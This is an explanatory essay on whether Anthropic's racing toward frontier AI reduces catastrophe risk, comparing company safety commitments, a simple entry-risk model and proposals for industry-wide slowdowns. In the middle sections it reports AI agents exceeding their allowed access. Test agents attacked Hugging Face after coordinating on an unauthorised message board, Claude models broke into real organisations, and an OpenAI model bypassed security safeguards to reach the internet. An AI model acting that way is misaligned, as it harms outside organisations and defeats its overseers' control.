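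The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws the opposite conclusion from the same admission in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic's racing makes other companies race too, both towards superintelligence and towards Anthropic's standard of safety. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers that standard badly inadequate. Amodei also accepts that a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for trying to be first.

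### Who has been more careful?

The lesser-harm version of the argument works only if Anthropic's rivals are more dangerous than Anthropic. One way to compare the companies is to look at what they promised and whether they did it.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, as its policy required, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons. In doing so it kept a promise that put it at some disadvantage. But days earlier it had narrowed its security standard for such models, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause. Both companies now let their rivals' behavior affect how careful they are.

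In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI followed. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them everything the promise implied, partly to protect trade secrets.

Some AI models also broke into other organisations' computers that year. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, after communicating through an unauthorised message board. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over enough computers to cause hundreds of billions of dollars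 in damage.

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that two Claude models and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during security tests that the company had set up wrongly. Amodei says the incidents at his company and others were similar to OpenAI's but less severe.

The Hugging Face attack seems to have been the worst of these incidents, but the two companies made much the same mistake by letting a model reach real targets during a test. Developers that disclose incidents may also look worse than those that don't. These events show that a company can care about safety and still lose control of a test, but they are much weaker evidence of how far apart Anthropic and OpenAI are.

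The difference in care may be larger between Anthropic and some other developers. Mowshowitz worries that xAI and Meta could easily produce risk reports that satisfy a law without making their models safer, though he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could do so too. So the case for Anthropic depends partly on who would take its place. The loss of care might be small if its customers and staff went to OpenAI, but could be greater if they went to a company that had never promised much about safety.

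### When one company holds back

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. One of its internal models had bypassed security safeguards and gained access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

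Google doesn't seem to have slowed down when OpenAI paused. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan website Freedom Bunker. Companies take months to prepare a model, so Google had probably planned these releases before the pause, and they aren't evidence that it sped up to take advantage.

Investors also funded a competitor. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic still went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had ever raised in a public listing, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

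Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to working on safety and security, and planned to move over 100 more. It continued some smaller research, which would make up part of the lost time. Within hours, OpenAI published an essay that proposed limits for the whole industry rather than a matching delay.

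Rivals sometimes copy each other's restraint. Within hours of Anthropic's promise in September to accept embedded evaluators, OpenAI agreed to do the same. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than falling six weeks behind. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. So far, competitors have been quicker to copy the measures that require less sacrifice.

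Anthropic had already seen a competitor step in quickly. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Defense Secretary said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

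This looks like almost perfect replacement, but Trump gave the department six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that switching would take longer than signing with OpenAI did. OpenAI also said that its agreement ruled out the same two uses, and a few days later, after public criticism, it strengthened the wording on surveillance. If those limits hold, Anthropic's refusal may have helped protect the public even though Anthropic lost the work. If they prove weak, the department got from OpenAI much of what Anthropic had refused.

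### A test for a careful company

Suppose a careful company is deciding whether to start building frontier AI. We can compare the risk of catastrophe with and without it, using four numbers:

- w is the chance that the careful company's system is the one that matters, for example because it is the first that people could lose control of.
- ro is the risk of catastrophe if another developer's system is the one that matters.
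- rs is the risk if the careful company's system is.
- d is the risk that the company adds by speeding up the race.

If the company stays out, the risk is ro. If it enters, its own system matters with probability w and another developer's with probability 1 − w, so the total is w × rs + (1 − w) × ro + d. That is lower than ro only if:

w(ro − rs) > d

With illustrative values of 0.25 for w, 0.30 for ro and 0.15 for rs, entering lowers the risk only if d is below 3.75 percentage points. That limit changes a lot with w, ro and rs, and nobody knows any of them well.

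| w | ro | rs | Limit on d (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 3.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 7.5 |

In the second row, the careful company is only slightly safer than its rivals, so even a small acceleration makes entry a mistake. If each extra year of preparation would lower the risk by 5 points, the limit of 3.75 points in the first row corresponds to an acceleration of nine months, and the limit of 1.25 points in the second to three months.

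A company might try to improve its case by getting further ahead, which increases w, but that would probably raise d too, as Amodei concedes. A better way is to make its rivals safer. If the company's example lowered ro from 0.30 to 0.28, the limit in the first row would rise from 3.75 to 5.25 points. The limit would fall if competition from the company led its rivals to cut corners.

For a company already building frontier AI, d in the test should include only the acceleration it would add by staying, because leaving wouldn't undo what it has already caused. Anthropic could therefore have been wrong to enter in 2021 and still be right to stay now.

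The test also assumes that only one system matters. Suppose any developer's system could cause a catastrophe alone, with risks of 30% for the others and 15% for the careful company. If those risks are independent, entry raises the total from 30% to 40.5%, before counting any acceleration. Entry would then reduce the total only if the company also protected people from other developers' systems, cutting the risk from those systems from 30% to below about 18%. Amodei does expect well-directed AI to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI, but it would have to be a very good defence. The assumption that only one system matters affects the answer more than most of the numbers in the table.

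### Does anyone have the right to take the risk?

Even if entry passes the test, some people think that no company may expose everyone to a risk of this size, whatever its rivals do. For example, if d is 2 points in the first row of the table, the company lowers the total risk from 30% to 28.25%, but only by building a system that would itself have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it turned out to be the one that matters. Carlsmith more or less agreed with this objection but took a job at Anthropic anyway.

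The company could answer that it makes everyone safer. Replacing one bomb seller with another may change who is killed, but if an AI catastrophe would kill everybody, making it less likely improves each person's own chance of survival. People might therefore ask the company to go ahead, just as the captives would ask Jim to shoot one of them.

But Jim did nothing to cause the soldiers' threat, while AI companies are partly responsible for the threats their competitors pose. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to compete with it, and each new competitor gives the others another reason to hurry. The captives could also tell Jim what they wanted, whereas nobody has asked the public whether it would accept this risk. And the people estimating w, ro, rs and d for a company usually work for it or own its shares.

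An absolute ban on imposing such risks seems too strong. If a company could cut the risk from 30% to 1% by taking part, few people would want it to stay out. A more reasonable rule would require a large and well-supported reduction in risk, and would require a public authority to decide whether the company may proceed. Amodei has partly met the second requirement by suggesting that governments should be able to block the training or release of a model, but until they can, Anthropic is making that decision for everyone else.

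Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. According to thezvi, Amodei does not explain why he expects Anthropic to find this out in time.

### Slowing down together

A company that thinks racing is dangerous, but expects quitting to achieve nothing, can try to slow everyone down at once. In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One version had 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

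Amodei published a plan on 12 September. Besides the embedded evaluators, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement that included China. The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Companies could break competition law by agreeing to slow down, so Amodei suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

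In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators at all frontier companies. A regulator could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though he didn't suggest values for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

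Anthropic is already trying a voluntary wait of 14 days, which the mathematician Olle Häggström finds almost laughably short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought that the driver ought to stop, and that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revises his estimate of Amodei's proposed speed to 85.

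Häggström's complaint is much stronger against the voluntary wait than against the proposed law. He supposes AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days under the law would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. The real delay would be shorter, because companies could continue other research during the waits, including with older models.

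David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, criticizes Amodei's plan from the other side. He calls it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could afford the rules and start-ups couldn't. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) also reports safety advocates' reply that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

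Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which answers part of Sacks's objection. But if open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, a developer outside the law could release a model with the same capabilities within half a year, without the safeguards. To prevent this, the law would need to cover any model above a certain level of capability, however small the company that made it.

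Another critic, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. That is a good reason to limit a regulator's powers and let companies appeal to the courts, but a weaker reason to leave the same decisions to a few chief executives.

In September the big AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but by early December Congress had passed nothing to enforce it. Huamani and Chan list commercial competition, the pursuit of profit and Trump's opposition among the obstacles. A voluntary agreement can still help companies that would slow down if they trusted each other to do the same, but Amodei now wants a legal requirement because such an agreement can't restrain a company that would rather race.

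China is the hardest case for any plan that begins in the United States. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and keep up their speed, American companies could wait 60 to 90 days only two or three times before losing their lead. But some of that speed comes from following American work, so slower progress at the frontier would probably slow them too. Amodei also wants to keep restricting Chinese developers' access to advanced chips and to foreign data centres. That could give the United States time to negotiate, though any agreement would need a way to detect secret training.
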